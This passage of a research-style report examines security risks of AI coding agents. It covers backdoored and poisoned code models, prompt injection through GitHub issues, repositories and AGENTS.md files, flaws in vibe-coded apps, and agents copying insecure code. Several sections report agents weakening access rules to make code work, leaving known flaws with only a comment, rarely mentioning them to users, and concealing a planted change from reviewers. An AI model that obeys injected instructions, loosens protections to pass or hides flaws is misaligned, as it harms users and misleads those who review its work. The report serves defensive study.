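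The third route needs no access to the training data. The attacker hides an instruction in a web page or a tool's output, and the teacher model follows it while the developer is recording the session. The recording then enters the training data as an example of good work, and the student model learns the same behavior. Poisoned samples made up 5% of the data for the shop agent and 2.3% for the web agent.

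In the tests, the trigger was the hidden instruction itself. The shop agent obeyed it in 17% of trials before training and 100% after, and the web agent in 41% before and 91.7% after, so the attack worsened an existing weakness. Part of the increase might come from the agents getting better at tasks in general, since the web agent could hardly complete any task before training. A student trained on clean sessions would be a better comparison than the agents before training.

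A coding agent's developer could be exposed to this third route if the teacher works in public repositories or reads web pages while its sessions are recorded. The study makes that plausible, but coding sessions are longer, and developers often keep only those that pass tests. That filter may not help, because a session can solve the task and still contain a harmful command.

Automatic screening gave patchy protection. Of four models built to detect unsafe content, the best found 69.3% of the poisoned web samples from the third route without flagging any clean ones. More than 370 of the 1,242 poisoned samples would remain in the data, which is between the amount that had some effect in the first experiment and the amount that nearly always worked. For the shop agent, the strictest model found 20.8% of the poisoned samples and also flagged half of the clean ones, which are full of addresses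 and card numbers. When GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, checked the agent's actions, it caught every attack on the web agent but none on the customer-service agent.

### Triggers that change the code

The backdoors described so far cause actions, but a backdoor can also change the code a model writes. The best-known early example is in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), for which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code normally and vulnerable code when the prompt contained a trigger such as a particular year. A range of safety training methods failed to remove the behaviour, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes.

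Later experiments support both parts of that result, though they don't repeat it exactly. The backdoors in Kerkoporta and in Boisvert and colleagues' work also survived further clean training, but their payloads were actions. Tran and colleagues used a formatting style as the trigger to make a newer model switch to vulnerable code. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada modified five open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) to insert malicious code into specific codebases. Mada found this simple and reliable regardless of the model's design. An agent encounters this kind of trigger as soon as it starts work on the targeted codebase.

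A model can also write less secure code in certain situations even though nobody seems to have planned it. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, an open model released by a Chinese company in January 2025. The security firm gave it 50 coding tasks and varied a phrase in the standing instructions that said who the code was for. Without the phrase, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code, compared with 27.2% when the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. References to the Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

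The Tibet result is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or about 20 more vulnerable programs among the 250 the model wrote for that phrase. CrowdStrike tested 121 versions of the instructions and describes the increase as "up to 50%", so the typical effect of a sensitive phrase was probably smaller. Another language model graded the answers. A person also checked 85 of them, and the model was right on about 91% of those.

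In a second test, CrowdStrike included several of the sensitive terms in a request for a complete website. The site had a sign-up form and a page for managing accounts, but it never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open that page. Every repetition of the test produced a site with severe flaws, and 35% of the sites stored passwords insecurely. A request for a football fan site led to milder problems.

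CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It tentatively suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line also taught it to associate certain groups with bad things, and that this association spread to its code. The results fit that explanation better than a deliberate backdoor, because a planted trigger would normally produce a particular flaw most of the time, while these phrases made a range of flaws somewhat more common.

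CrowdStrike found the same pattern, often stronger, in a smaller model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. The smaller model may have inherited the bias from R1, and the same team tested both models with the same method, so this isn't an independent replication. CrowdStrike put the sensitive words in the model's instructions, so the tests don't show whether an agent would write worse code after finding them in a project's files.

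## Why poison training data when a malicious instruction may do?

Coding agents read bug reports, documentation and source files written by strangers. An attacker who wants an agent to run a command can put an instruction in one of these today, without tampering with any training data. Poisoning is slower, because a developer has to collect the material, train a model on it and release the model before the poison can have any effect. It may also fail, and the attacker won't know until the model is released. If planting an instruction works, there seems to be little reason to poison training data.

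How strong this objection is depends on how often such instructions work on current agents, and on which victims they can reach.

### How an injection differs from a backdoor

In prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in text that the model reads, which can work even if the model's training data was clean. Nakibly and Babo (2026) explain in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* that a model receives its instructions and its data in the same stream of tokens and has no reliable way to separate them. A backdoor, by contrast, is in the model's weights, so its trigger need not contain any instruction.

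Replacing the model with a clean copy would disable a backdoor but not an injection, which depends on the attacker's text in the project. Deleting that text would stop the injection, but a backdoor with a naturally occurring trigger would still work.

An attacker can use the same file for either attack. Suppose the attacker publishes a troubleshooting guide that recommends a harmful command. An agent that reads the guide while repairing a build may run the command, which is prompt injection. If a crawler collects the guide and thousands like it, a model trained on them may learn to issue the command without reading the guide, which is data poisoning. The guide could also contain the trigger for a backdoor that some models already have.

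A malicious project may contain harmful code that runs when the agent installs or tests the project. The attack works if the model fails to detect the code, so it needs no hidden instruction. Researchers call this "repository poisoning", although it changes no training data. It supports the same objection because here too the attacker doesn't have to wait for a new model.

### Malicious issues and repositories in the laboratory

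*IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) tested three coding agents, Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop, on GitHub issues with harmful instructions hidden in them. The models were GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents carried out the harmful action in 66.5% of runs. When an attack failed, it was almost always because the model refused, not because the harness blocked it.

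The figure varied by attack, according to Daniel Vaughan's blog post on *IssueTrojanBench*. Agents installed an attacker's package in 96.6% of the relevant runs and weakened their own instruction files in 84.7%. They less often installed scripts that would run again later (59.8%) or overloaded the machine (24.9%). The rate was 84.8% for GPT-5.3 Codex and 41.1% for Sonnet 4.6.

The 4,176 runs provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests would. Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents* points out that all 696 malicious issues were variants of six originals from two Python projects, and that every run used the same wording for the developer's request. Superficial changes, such as switching from English to French, didn't affect the outcome. The benchmark therefore shows that these attacks can work very well, but it doesn't measure how often a typical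 malicious issue would succeed.

*Trojan Horse* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested harmful code hidden in repositories. The researchers' software automatically placed the code where an agent would run it during an ordinary task, then revised the disguise after each failure. It succeeded in 384 of 536 cases (71.6%), after an average of about seven trials each. The researchers then tried those 384 repositories on other models.

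| Harness | Model attacked | Success after repeated trials | Another model in the same harness | Success when reusing the 384 repositories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4-Flash | 75.0% | V4-Pro | 56.8% |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Luna | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.5% |
| Claude Code | Opus 4.8 | 64.7% | Opus 5 | 25.5% |
| OpenClaw | GLM-5.2 | 73.8% | GLM-5.3 | 25.5% |

The reuse figures are closer to what an attacker could expect from an agent they hadn't practised on. They are still higher than they would be for an average malicious repository, because all 384 had already fooled at least one agent. But an attacker could select repositories in the same way.

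Less careful attacks did much worse. When the researchers hid the code in a random place and tried only once, they stole data from the DeepSeek agent in 2.9% of cases and never destroyed its files. Changing the model shifted the results by 22 to 31 percentage points, compared with at most 9.1 for changing the harness.

The attack's success also depends on what the user asks the agent to do. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put data-stealing scripts in 20 real projects and tested Codex with GPT-5.4 in 1,920 runs. The scripts succeeded 45.5% of the time when the user asked the agent to run the project's tests, 24.9% when the user asked it to install the project, and 8.6% when the user asked it to fix a bug. Adding security rules to the agent's instructions led to more warnings but didn't clearly reduce the thefts, often because the warning came after the script had run.

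A developer who ran the same tests by hand could also trigger the scripts. The results from Yang and colleagues and from Zhu and colleagues show that an attacker can exploit current agents without altering a model. Neither group compared agents with people, so the results don't show that agents are easier to fool.

### Injections that people have posted on GitHub

Nakibly and Babo looked for real attacks in 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments, mostly from 2026. They searched for text that agents receive but GitHub doesn't display to human readers, and found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. This count is a lower bound because they didn't include visible instructions.

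The attacks were rare, but 24 of the 43 addressed a particular agent that the project used, usually one that sorted incoming issues. Nine named the agent's actual tools or output fields, so the attackers had evidently studied the project's setup. Nineteen attacks tried to steal credentials. Another, in a small game project, asked a coding agent to give one player a million points whenever someone used a new command and to keep this secret during code review. An injection can therefore produce vulnerable code as well as a harmful command.

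Nakibly and Babo tested the 43 attacks on five models with simulated tools. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest, carried out eight. GPT-5.6 Terra and the Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5 models carried out none, but Opus returned no answer in 22 cases and so didn't do the legitimate work in those cases either.

These rates are far below those in Singh and colleagues' benchmark. The models were mostly newer, and each gave only one response, so an attack that needed several steps was less likely to succeed. Many of the real attacks were also crude, with fake system notices and demands to override earlier instructions. A request to install a package, by contrast, looks like a normal part of fixing a bug.

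Other tests confirm that success depends heavily on the details, so no single injection rate applies to all coding agents. *GitInject* (2026) tried to steal a token through the text of an issue and failed in all five runs on each of three Claude models. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Codex and another agent, OpenCode, each leaked a planted token after reading an instruction in a documentation file, but no agent followed instructions in a code comment or a project's introductory README file.

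### A dependency that rewrites the agent's instructions

Many projects contain a file of standing instructions for agents, often called AGENTS.md. Agents normally trust this file, so an attacker who can change it doesn't have to trick an agent into treating a stranger's comment as an instruction.

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes doing this through a dependency, a package that the project needs in order to run. The company's security testers built a malicious package that rewrote AGENTS.md only when it detected Codex. When a developer asked Codex to change a greeting, it instead added a five-minute delay to the program and a comment asking AI tools not to mention the delay when summarising the change.

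According to NVIDIA's page, OpenAI replied that this doesn't significantly increase the risk already posed by a compromised dependency. That is fair with respect to access, since a malicious package can already run its own code and could edit the program directly. But the agent helps the attacker hide the change by submitting it under a description that matches the developer's request, and the change stays in the project even if someone later removes the package.

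### Comparing the two routes

For a model that an attacker hopes to poison through its training data, the main differences are as follows.

| | Prompt injection | Data poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | None once an agent reads the text | Until a developer trains and releases a model |
| Cost | Little for a simple attempt; more for testing disguises | About 100 recorded sessions in one experiment with a small dataset; about 500,000 web documents in another |
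| Control over the victim | The attacker can choose a project and study its agent | The attacker can't choose who uses the model, but a trigger can single out a company |
| Users reached | Those whose agents read the text | Potentially anyone who uses the model and meets the trigger |
| After the attacker deletes the source | Stops for new readers, unless copies or altered files remain | Continues in every copy of the model |
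| Detection | Defenders can search for the text | The project may contain nothing suspicious, and a planted flaw can look accidental |
| Repair | Remove the text, undo the changes and replace stolen credentials | The same clean-up, plus a new or retrained model |

Injections are easy to delete, but people often leave them up. In November 2026, Nakibly and Babo found 34 of their 43 attacks still online and unchanged, some in issues that the maintainers had closed. Filtering out hidden comments works better. With the comments removed, none of the five models carried out any of the attacks, but the filter would also remove legitimate notes that projects leave for their own agents.

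An injection can outlast its source if the agent changes its own instruction file, as agents often did in Singh and colleagues' tests. A poisoned model can also be easier to make safe than the table suggests. The command in Hu and colleagues' pretraining study downloaded a script from a fixed address, so blocking that address would stop the attack on every machine without retraining. The attacker would also have to keep control of the address for as long as it took to train and release the model. A backdoor that makes the model write vulnerable code avoids both problems because it doesn't need an address.

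Poisoning's main advantage is its reach, though malicious instructions can spread widely too. An attacker can put one in a popular package or publish a malicious repository under a name that agents are likely to request by mistake. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) reports that the second method worked on all six coding assistants tested, including Cursor, Gemini CLI and Copilot Chat.

Suppose 200 agents open a malicious repository and 25% of them, or 50, run its payload. A poisoned model that encountered its trigger 10,000 times would need a success rate of only 0.5% to do as much harm. Hu and colleagues' rare-string backdoor exceeded that rate with 500,000 poisoned documents but not with 2,500. A rare string also wouldn't appear 10,000 times unless the attacker put it there. A company's name might appear that often, but it's still unknown how many poisoned documents that trigger would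 need.

### The record of real poisoning

The poisoning experiments don't show that anyone has poisoned a commercial code model, because the researchers worked on models under their own control. Aghakhani and colleagues, for example, drew code from 18,310 public repositories, but they added the poison and did the fine-tuning themselves. The nonsense page that Zhang and colleagues found in a public training corpus contained no backdoor.

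OpenAI's *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced the original Codex model, already warned in 2021 that an attacker could insert material into training data to make a model suggest vulnerable or malicious code. It added that bad suggestions could become a new kind of supply-chain risk if many people came to depend on such models.

None of this work documents a confirmed poisoning attack on a commercial model. That is only weak evidence that none has happened, because outsiders would struggle to confirm an attack without a clean copy of the model. Prompt injection leaves text that investigators can find and quote, so it will tend to be overrepresented in the public record relative to poisoning.

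### When poisoning would be worth the wait

For most attackers today, injection is a better choice than poisoning, which makes it the more immediate threat. It takes few resources, the attacker can quickly see whether it works, and real attackers are already trying it. The threat is most immediate for agents that read strangers' text while holding credentials, so organisations that run such agents should deal with injection first.

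Poisoning makes more sense when the victims will never open the attacker's files. A company might let its agents read only its own code, which would block most injections from outside, but a backdoor triggered by the company's name could still work. The attacker would need enough poisoned material to get through the developer's filters, a trigger that occurs in the victim's normal work, and a payload that is still useful months later. Poisoning loses most of its advantage if the attacker has to place a rare trigger in the victim's project.

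Better defences against injection could also make poisoning more attractive, because a model that ignores all instructions from untrusted sources may still respond to a trigger. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026), every combination of agent and model handled malicious advice correctly when it arrived in a program's error message. The connection error that triggered Microsoft's Lazarus backdoor, however, contained no advice or instruction.

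## What happens when the user cannot read the program?

Unlike developers who choose not to review an agent's code, many people who now build software with agents can't review it, because they never learned to read code. They describe the program they want, try it out and publish it.

### From weekend projects to live websites

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" in a social media post in February 2025. He told a model what he wanted, accepted its changes without reading them, and pasted in error messages until the program worked. Karpathy is an expert programmer, and he was talking about throwaway weekend projects.

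People soon used the method for much more. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a July 2025 survey in which 75% of respondents were vibe coding and 90% of those were satisfied with it. The survey went to subscribers of a technology news site, so it is weak evidence about the general public. The paper also cites a survey in which programmers with less than a year's experience were especially likely to be optimistic about vibe coding.

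Lovable, a service that builds web apps from a description, reported more than eight million users and over 100,000 new apps a day in early 2026, according to *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026). These figures don't show how many of the users can program.

Deng and colleagues collected 9,041 open-source apps made with Lovable or Claude Code, in which AI had written at least 90% of the lines and made at least 90% of the commits. The median app had about 8,250 lines of code, with just over eight days between its first and last commits. About 96% were web apps, and 11% were live on the internet. Some of the makers were probably programmers, so the collection represents apps written nearly entirely by an agent, whether or not their makers could read the code.

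### An app that works and a database that answers anyone

Suppose a yoga teacher asks a coding agent to build a booking website. The agent writes pages that run in each visitor's browser and stores the bookings in an online database. When a customer named Ana logs in, her browser requests her bookings from the database and displays them. The request carries a key that identifies the website, and every visitor's browser has a copy of it.

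The teacher tests the site with two accounts, and each shows only its own bookings. When she logs out, she gets the login form. But the database returns only Ana's bookings because Ana's browser requested only those. A stranger can send the database a different request without using the website's pages. To protect the data, the database needs row-level security, a rule that checks whether the person making the request may see each row of a table.

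| What someone does | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ana opens her bookings page | Ana's bookings | Ana's bookings |
| Ben opens his bookings page | Ben's bookings | Ben's bookings |
| A stranger opens the page without logging in | The login form | The login form |
| A stranger asks the database for all bookings | Everyone's bookings | Nothing |

The teacher can check the first three rows by using the site. She would think to check the fourth only if she knew about the rule.

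Real apps built with Lovable had this flaw. Palmer (2025), in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, dates the discovery to March 20, 2025, and explains that Lovable's apps run mainly in the browser and depend on outside services for login and storage. The database rules often didn't match what the pages were supposed to allow. According to *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, an outsider could read or change data in the affected apps without logging in. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), the Spanish government's record, rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity.

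In early 2026, the security firm Wiz found a similar gap at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents whose founder said he hadn't written any of its code. Outsiders could read and change the site's database, which held about 1.5 million tokens that agents used to log in.

### Scoring function and security separately

Researchers can test for flaws that a user wouldn't notice. Zhao and colleagues built a benchmark called SusVibes from 186 features of open-source Python projects. Programmers had once written each feature with a security flaw that the project later fixed. The researchers removed the feature and had an agent write it again from a description that didn't mention the risk. One set of tests checked whether the new code worked, and another checked whether it had the original flaw.

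The agent that completed the most tasks used Claude 4 Sonnet. Its code worked on 57.0% of tasks, but it worked and passed the security tests on only 11.8%, so about four in five of its working solutions failed those tests. The first version of the benchmark, from December 2025, had 200 tasks and gave similar results (61% and 10.5%).

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 450 tasks in seven programming languages. The researchers made three tasks from each of 150 real vulnerabilities, asking the agent to write a function, a whole file, or a larger part of the program. The last column shows the result when they added one sentence asking for code "free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

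| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Works and is secure, with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | Not tested |

Writing more of the program from scratch didn't generally make it less secure. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on both measures in 20.0% of the function tasks and 30.7% of the largest ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent working within existing code can end up repeating the original flawed design, while an agent that designs a whole module can choose its own checks.

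The type of flaw mattered more. Across the six models, 34.3% of attempts worked and were secure when the danger was a memory error, such as reading past the end of a list, which careful programmers routinely prevent. The figure was 0.7% when the danger was that the program would reveal data it should withhold. To avoid that flaw, the agent has to work out who should see which data, because that information isn't in the task description and wouldn't be in the yoga teacher's request either.

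In one task, Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a tool that imports settings from uploaded files. It wrote 33 checks for its code and found and fixed a problem with damaged files. Its code passed all 14 of the researchers' functional tests but failed all four security tests, because a malicious file could make the server carry out unwanted actions. None of the 33 checks had used such a file. Like the teacher, the agent had checked only that the program worked for honest users.

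Both benchmarks use tasks on which programmers had already made mistakes, and Wu and colleagues favoured the harder ones, so we can't conclude that only a quarter of agents' ordinary code is secure. The scores could also be too high, since a solution that avoids the original flaw may contain another. Members of the team behind Qwen co-wrote the newer study, and a Qwen model helped write its tests and task descriptions, though Qwen scored in the middle of the group.

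### Asking for secure code

A user who can't recognise a flaw can still ask the agent to avoid one. In SusVibes, this helped little. The share of solutions that were both working and secure rose from 11.8% to 15.1% when the agent was told what kind of flaw to expect, and to 14.5% when it chose the likely flaws from a list. The share that worked, whether secure or not, fell to 55.4% in the first case and 50.0% in the second. The comparison understates the value of asking, because the original prompt already included a general reminder about security.

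The reminder in the newer benchmark helped three of the four models by 15 to 21 percentage points and hardly affected whether their code worked. More than half of the tasks still ended without a working, secure solution. The reminder did little to stop programs from revealing private data or fetching any web address a stranger supplied.

A longer list of requirements may work better. In *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, Andročec (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 build six web apps twice. For each app, the second prompt repeated the first and added general security requirements, such as storing passwords safely and checking who may access each item. Testing found 51 flaws in the first set and 24 in the second, and all 13 critical or high-severity flaws were in the first set. But Andročec generated each version only once and was the only person judging the flaws, so chance or judgment could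 explain some of the difference.

Few non-programmers could write that list themselves, though they could copy it. Deng and colleagues tested simpler requests by restoring real apps to the point just before an agent had introduced a flaw. They gave a newer agent the same job and checked whether it introduced the flaw again. They tested 70 flaws, with three attempts at each under every condition.

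| Condition | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| Short request from a non-expert, GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.7% |
| Same, asking for code "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| Same, with security instructions in the harness | 11.9% |
| Same, asking the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Same short request, stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 26.2% |
| Detailed request with technical instructions | 45.7% |

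A user needs no security knowledge to add the phrase "ready for production", and it more than halved the rate. The detailed request did worst, apparently because the agent followed the instructions literally and used less judgment. A user who pastes in technical advice without understanding it could therefore end up with a less secure program.

In 90 of the 434 runs in which the flaw returned, the agent's own record mentioned the danger. In those runs, the agent often left a warning or a code comment instead of fixing the flaw, and a comment doesn't help a user who doesn't read the code.

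GPT-5.6 Sol did much better in this experiment than in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, where about 72% of its working solutions were insecure. The choice of flaws probably explains much of the difference. Wu and colleagues picked hard cases, mostly from established projects, while Deng and colleagues used mistakes that earlier agents had made in new apps. Because an agent's rate of insecure code depends heavily on the tasks, neither figure is a safe estimate for a new booking website.

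### Flaws in apps that people use

Deng and colleagues examined 200 live web apps, chosen at random from their collection, to see which flaws reach the public. They searched each app's code with four combinations of AI agents and security instructions, which produced 11,150 reports, many of them duplicates. After another agent filtered out false alarms, two researchers checked the remaining candidates against the code and the live site and confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities.

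Of the 200 apps, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability, and the median affected app had six. The researchers rated about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities critical or high. The most common type, found in 64% of the apps, was broken access control, which lets people see or do things they shouldn't. One of these apps was a healthcare provider's site that exposed a large amount of customer information.

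In 55.5% of cases, the code broke a security rule that the user hadn't stated. Another 4.2% came from work that the agent had marked for later and never finished. One app's login page let people in without checking their passwords, and the agent had left a note in the code to add the check once the database had a place for passwords.

The study has no comparable group of human-written apps, so it can't show that vibe coding made its apps less secure. It also covers only apps whose code is public. But the researchers checked that AI had introduced each flaw, and the sites were already online, so these results are better evidence of real exposure than the benchmark results.

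DryRun Security, a company that sells code-scanning tools, published a smaller test in March 2026. It had Claude Code, Codex and Gemini each build a family health app and a racing game through a series of pull requests. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* reports that 26 of the 30 pull requests contained at least one vulnerability. DryRun counted 143 issues during development, but its final scans of the six programs found 53. The web app had nine issues before the agents started, and Codex's version ended with eight. DryRun assessed the code with its own product, and it benefits if customers think agents need one. Still, it too found broken access control with every agent and in both apps.

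Researchers at Georgia Tech's SSLab search public vulnerability records for signs that AI wrote the faulty code. Their *Vibe Security Radar* listed 78 such cases between May 2025 and March 24, 2026, 43 of them critical or high severity. The monthly count rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*.

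The total is small next to the 46,831 records the researchers searched, but it doesn't show how many of those problems AI caused. The method depends on traces that coding tools leave in a project's history, and many developers remove those traces. OpenClaw had more than 300 published security problems and appears to have been largely vibe-coded, yet the researchers could confidently link only about 20 of them to AI. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, estimated in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the true number of AI-linked cases was five to ten times the number detected.

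The rise in early 2026 could be due to greater use of AI, more searching for flaws, or worse code, and the count alone isn't enough to distinguish between these. The count also includes software by professionals who used AI. It will rarely include a hobbyist's website, because public records mostly cover software that other people install.

### A planted flaw among accidental ones

All of this evidence concerns accidental flaws. The experiments used ordinary models, and none of the field studies traced a flaw to poisoned training data. The claims below about planted flaws are therefore inferences.

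A planted flaw in a vibe-coded app would also go uninspected. Professional developers with a poisoned generation tool usually kept its flaws, so losing the developer's own review matters less than losing the later checks. A person building alone has no colleague to read the change before it goes live. If a stranger reports the flaw, the owner has to ask an agent to repair it, and a poisoned model might write the same flaw again. Approval prompts also do little to stop a harmful command when the user doesn't know what the command does.

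However, an attacker may have little reason to plant a flaw in apps that already have so many. Suppose there are 10,000 live apps, and a poisoned model has put its flaw in 50 of them. If 64% of apps have broken access control, as in Deng and colleagues' sample, about 32 of those 50 would already be vulnerable. The poisoning would add about 18 vulnerable apps to the existing 6,400.

An attacker who doesn't care who the victim is could search for accidental flaws instead of planting them. Planting flaws would become more worthwhile if agents stopped making common mistakes.

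Investigators would struggle to tell that the 50 flaws were planted, because a missing database rule, like a call to ECB, doesn't show who caused it. Finding the same flaw in many apps wouldn't prove an attack either, since models make the same mistakes without an attacker's help. Kimi-K3, Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 all used the same unsafe setting in the file-import task. In another task, all six models wrote code that would let a stranger read almost any file on the server.

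Ordinary training can make a model repeat a particular flaw. Security experts reviewed 120 failed attempts from Wu and colleagues' benchmark and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including its vulnerability. A poisoned model might also repeat a flaw, so repetition alone wouldn't prove an attack.

### What a platform can do for its users

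The best reply to these worries is that users shouldn't have to read code, because the platform can protect them with secure defaults. The yoga teacher's database, for example, could refuse every request until a rule allows it. If the agent forgot to write the rule, the teacher would notice immediately because the bookings page would be empty.

The weak point comes when the agent fixes a problem. The teacher will ask it to make the bookings appear, and the quickest fix is a rule that lets everyone see everything. Deng and colleagues attributed 100 of the 1,186 vulnerabilities in their study to fixes like this, where an agent weakened a protection to get something working. In one app, the agent responded to a login error by adding a second way to log in, with the username and password written into the code. A platform would have to stop the agent from loosening certain rules, or at least explain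 in plain language what the change would expose.

Platforms can also scan the apps that people build. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) describes a Lovable feature that uses language models to look for security problems and can fix them automatically. Deng and colleagues found similarly high rates of vulnerability in apps made with Lovable and with Claude Code, so Lovable's protections evidently didn't solve the problem in their sample. They don't report which owners had used the scan, or whether it existed when the owners built their apps, so it is hard to tell how much it helps.

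A scan can easily confirm that a database table has an access rule, but judging whether the rule is right requires knowing what the owner intended. Different tools also find different flaws. In Andročec's study, only 12 of the 75 confirmed flaws were found by more than one method. Confirming the most serious flaw, which let an attacker forge login tokens and take over other users' accounts, required a manual test.

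The evidence for better default instructions is stronger. The security instructions in Deng and colleagues' harness more than halved the rate at which old flaws returned, and a platform could include them without asking the user to do anything. They didn't help with work the agent had put off, where the flaw came back in six of 21 runs with or without them.

Whether platforms will do all this depends partly on who they think is responsible. According to NVD, Lovable disputes the official record of its access-control flaw, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data. Hosting companies commonly have this arrangement with professional developers, but it works badly for customers who chose the service because they can't program, since they may not know there is anything to protect.

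A platform could also limit planted flaws by giving every app the same login and access-control components, written and checked by specialists. The model would then have fewer chances to write a payload in the most sensitive parts of the program. If someone discovered a planted flaw, a company that hosts its customers' apps could search all of them for it, including those whose owners would never have looked.

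## Do coding agents copy vulnerabilities already in a codebase?

A coding agent can copy a vulnerability already in a repository into new code without any retraining, whether or not an attacker planted it. Before adding a function, the agent usually looks through the project for similar code. The model tends to imitate what it finds, so if the existing functions lack a safety check, the new one may lack it too. Programmers want most of this imitation because consistent code is easier to maintain.

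*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) gives an example from OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol had to fill in missing code for one type of card, and it read the matching code for another type in a neighbouring file. That code checked that the data would fit in the memory reserved for it, and the agent included the same check in the new code. When the researchers removed the check from the neighbouring file, the agent left it out, and an attack on the new code succeeded.

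### The same task beside secure and insecure code

Sun and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, agents wrote the server side of 24 web applications in each of four programming frameworks, for a total of 96 tasks. The project contained zero to five other finished applications, which the new one didn't need. These were either all secure or all insecure, and the insecure ones had types of flaws that the new application could also have. The agents did each task three times, and an attempt counted as a success if the application passed every functional and security test.

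The table shows how the neighbours changed the success rate, in percentage points. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the others.

| Agent's model | Insecure neighbours, compared with none | Secure neighbours, compared with none | Gap between secure and insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | −4.5 | +1.4 | about 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.1 | about +2.8 | about 4.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about −3.5 | +9.0 | 12.5 |
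| Average | −3.4 | +4.4 | 7.8 |

The average fall of 3.4 points is the harm from insecure neighbours alone. It amounts to about ten of each agent's 288 attempts. A fall that small could be chance for a single agent, but it occurred in all three. The 7.8-point gap also includes the benefit of secure neighbours, which was slightly larger than the harm.

The second experiment used real C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg. The researchers chose 20 places that had once contained a memory error, removed the code there and asked agents to write it again from a short description. They prepared two versions of each project, one in which similar code elsewhere was mostly secure and one in which it was mostly insecure. They tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra as well as the other three models, and ran each model five times on every task.

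On average, the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower in the insecure version. The smallest gap was 25 points. The largest was 49, for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose share fell from 91% to 42%.

Every version of this experiment included similar code, because the agents needed the surrounding project to do the work. The 35.4 points therefore combine harm and benefit, and should be compared with the 7.8 for web applications rather than the 3.4. Sun and colleagues suggest that agents copy more when they have to rely on existing code. That is plausible, but the experiments also differed in programming language, type of flaw and scoring. A C or C++ solution counted as secure if it compiled and withstood one known attack.

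The C and C++ tasks also made copying more likely, because the researchers picked places with similar code elsewhere in the project. Their automatic search found such code in only 253 of 804 candidate cases, so the large gap probably doesn't apply to most of the code an agent writes.

Agents copied particular patterns rather than becoming generally careless in a carelessly written project. Neighbours with unrelated types of flaws had small and inconsistent effects, even when the researchers told the agents to follow the existing style. Under the same instruction, five related neighbours had a stronger effect than one, whether they made the agents' code more secure or less.

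Insecure code can influence a model's suggestions even after a developer deletes it. Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Tab, Tab, Bug*, studied code editors that predict a programmer's next change. These editors send the model recently viewed files and recent edits, including edits the programmer has undone. In some test scenarios, over 70% of suggestions contained exploitable patterns, yet only 12.3% of surveyed developers said they explicitly checked suggestions for security.

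### Agents that recognise the flaw they copied

Sun and colleagues questioned GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra about vulnerable C and C++ code the agents had just written. When asked whether the code contained any bugs, the agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases. In a separate copy of each conversation, the researchers asked why the agent had written the code that way. In 76.5% of cases, it replied that it was following code elsewhere in the project, which had a similar flaw.

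A model's explanation of its own output may be wrong, but the experiment supports this one because the results changed when the researchers changed only the surrounding code. The high recognition rate also makes ignorance an unlikely cause of most of these flaws.

However, being asked about bugs may have prompted the agents to look for problems they hadn't considered while writing. They rarely mentioned the flaw without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned about it in its closing message in 11.8% of vulnerable cases and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, while the other three models never did. A user who reads only that message would usually have no reason to suspect a flaw.

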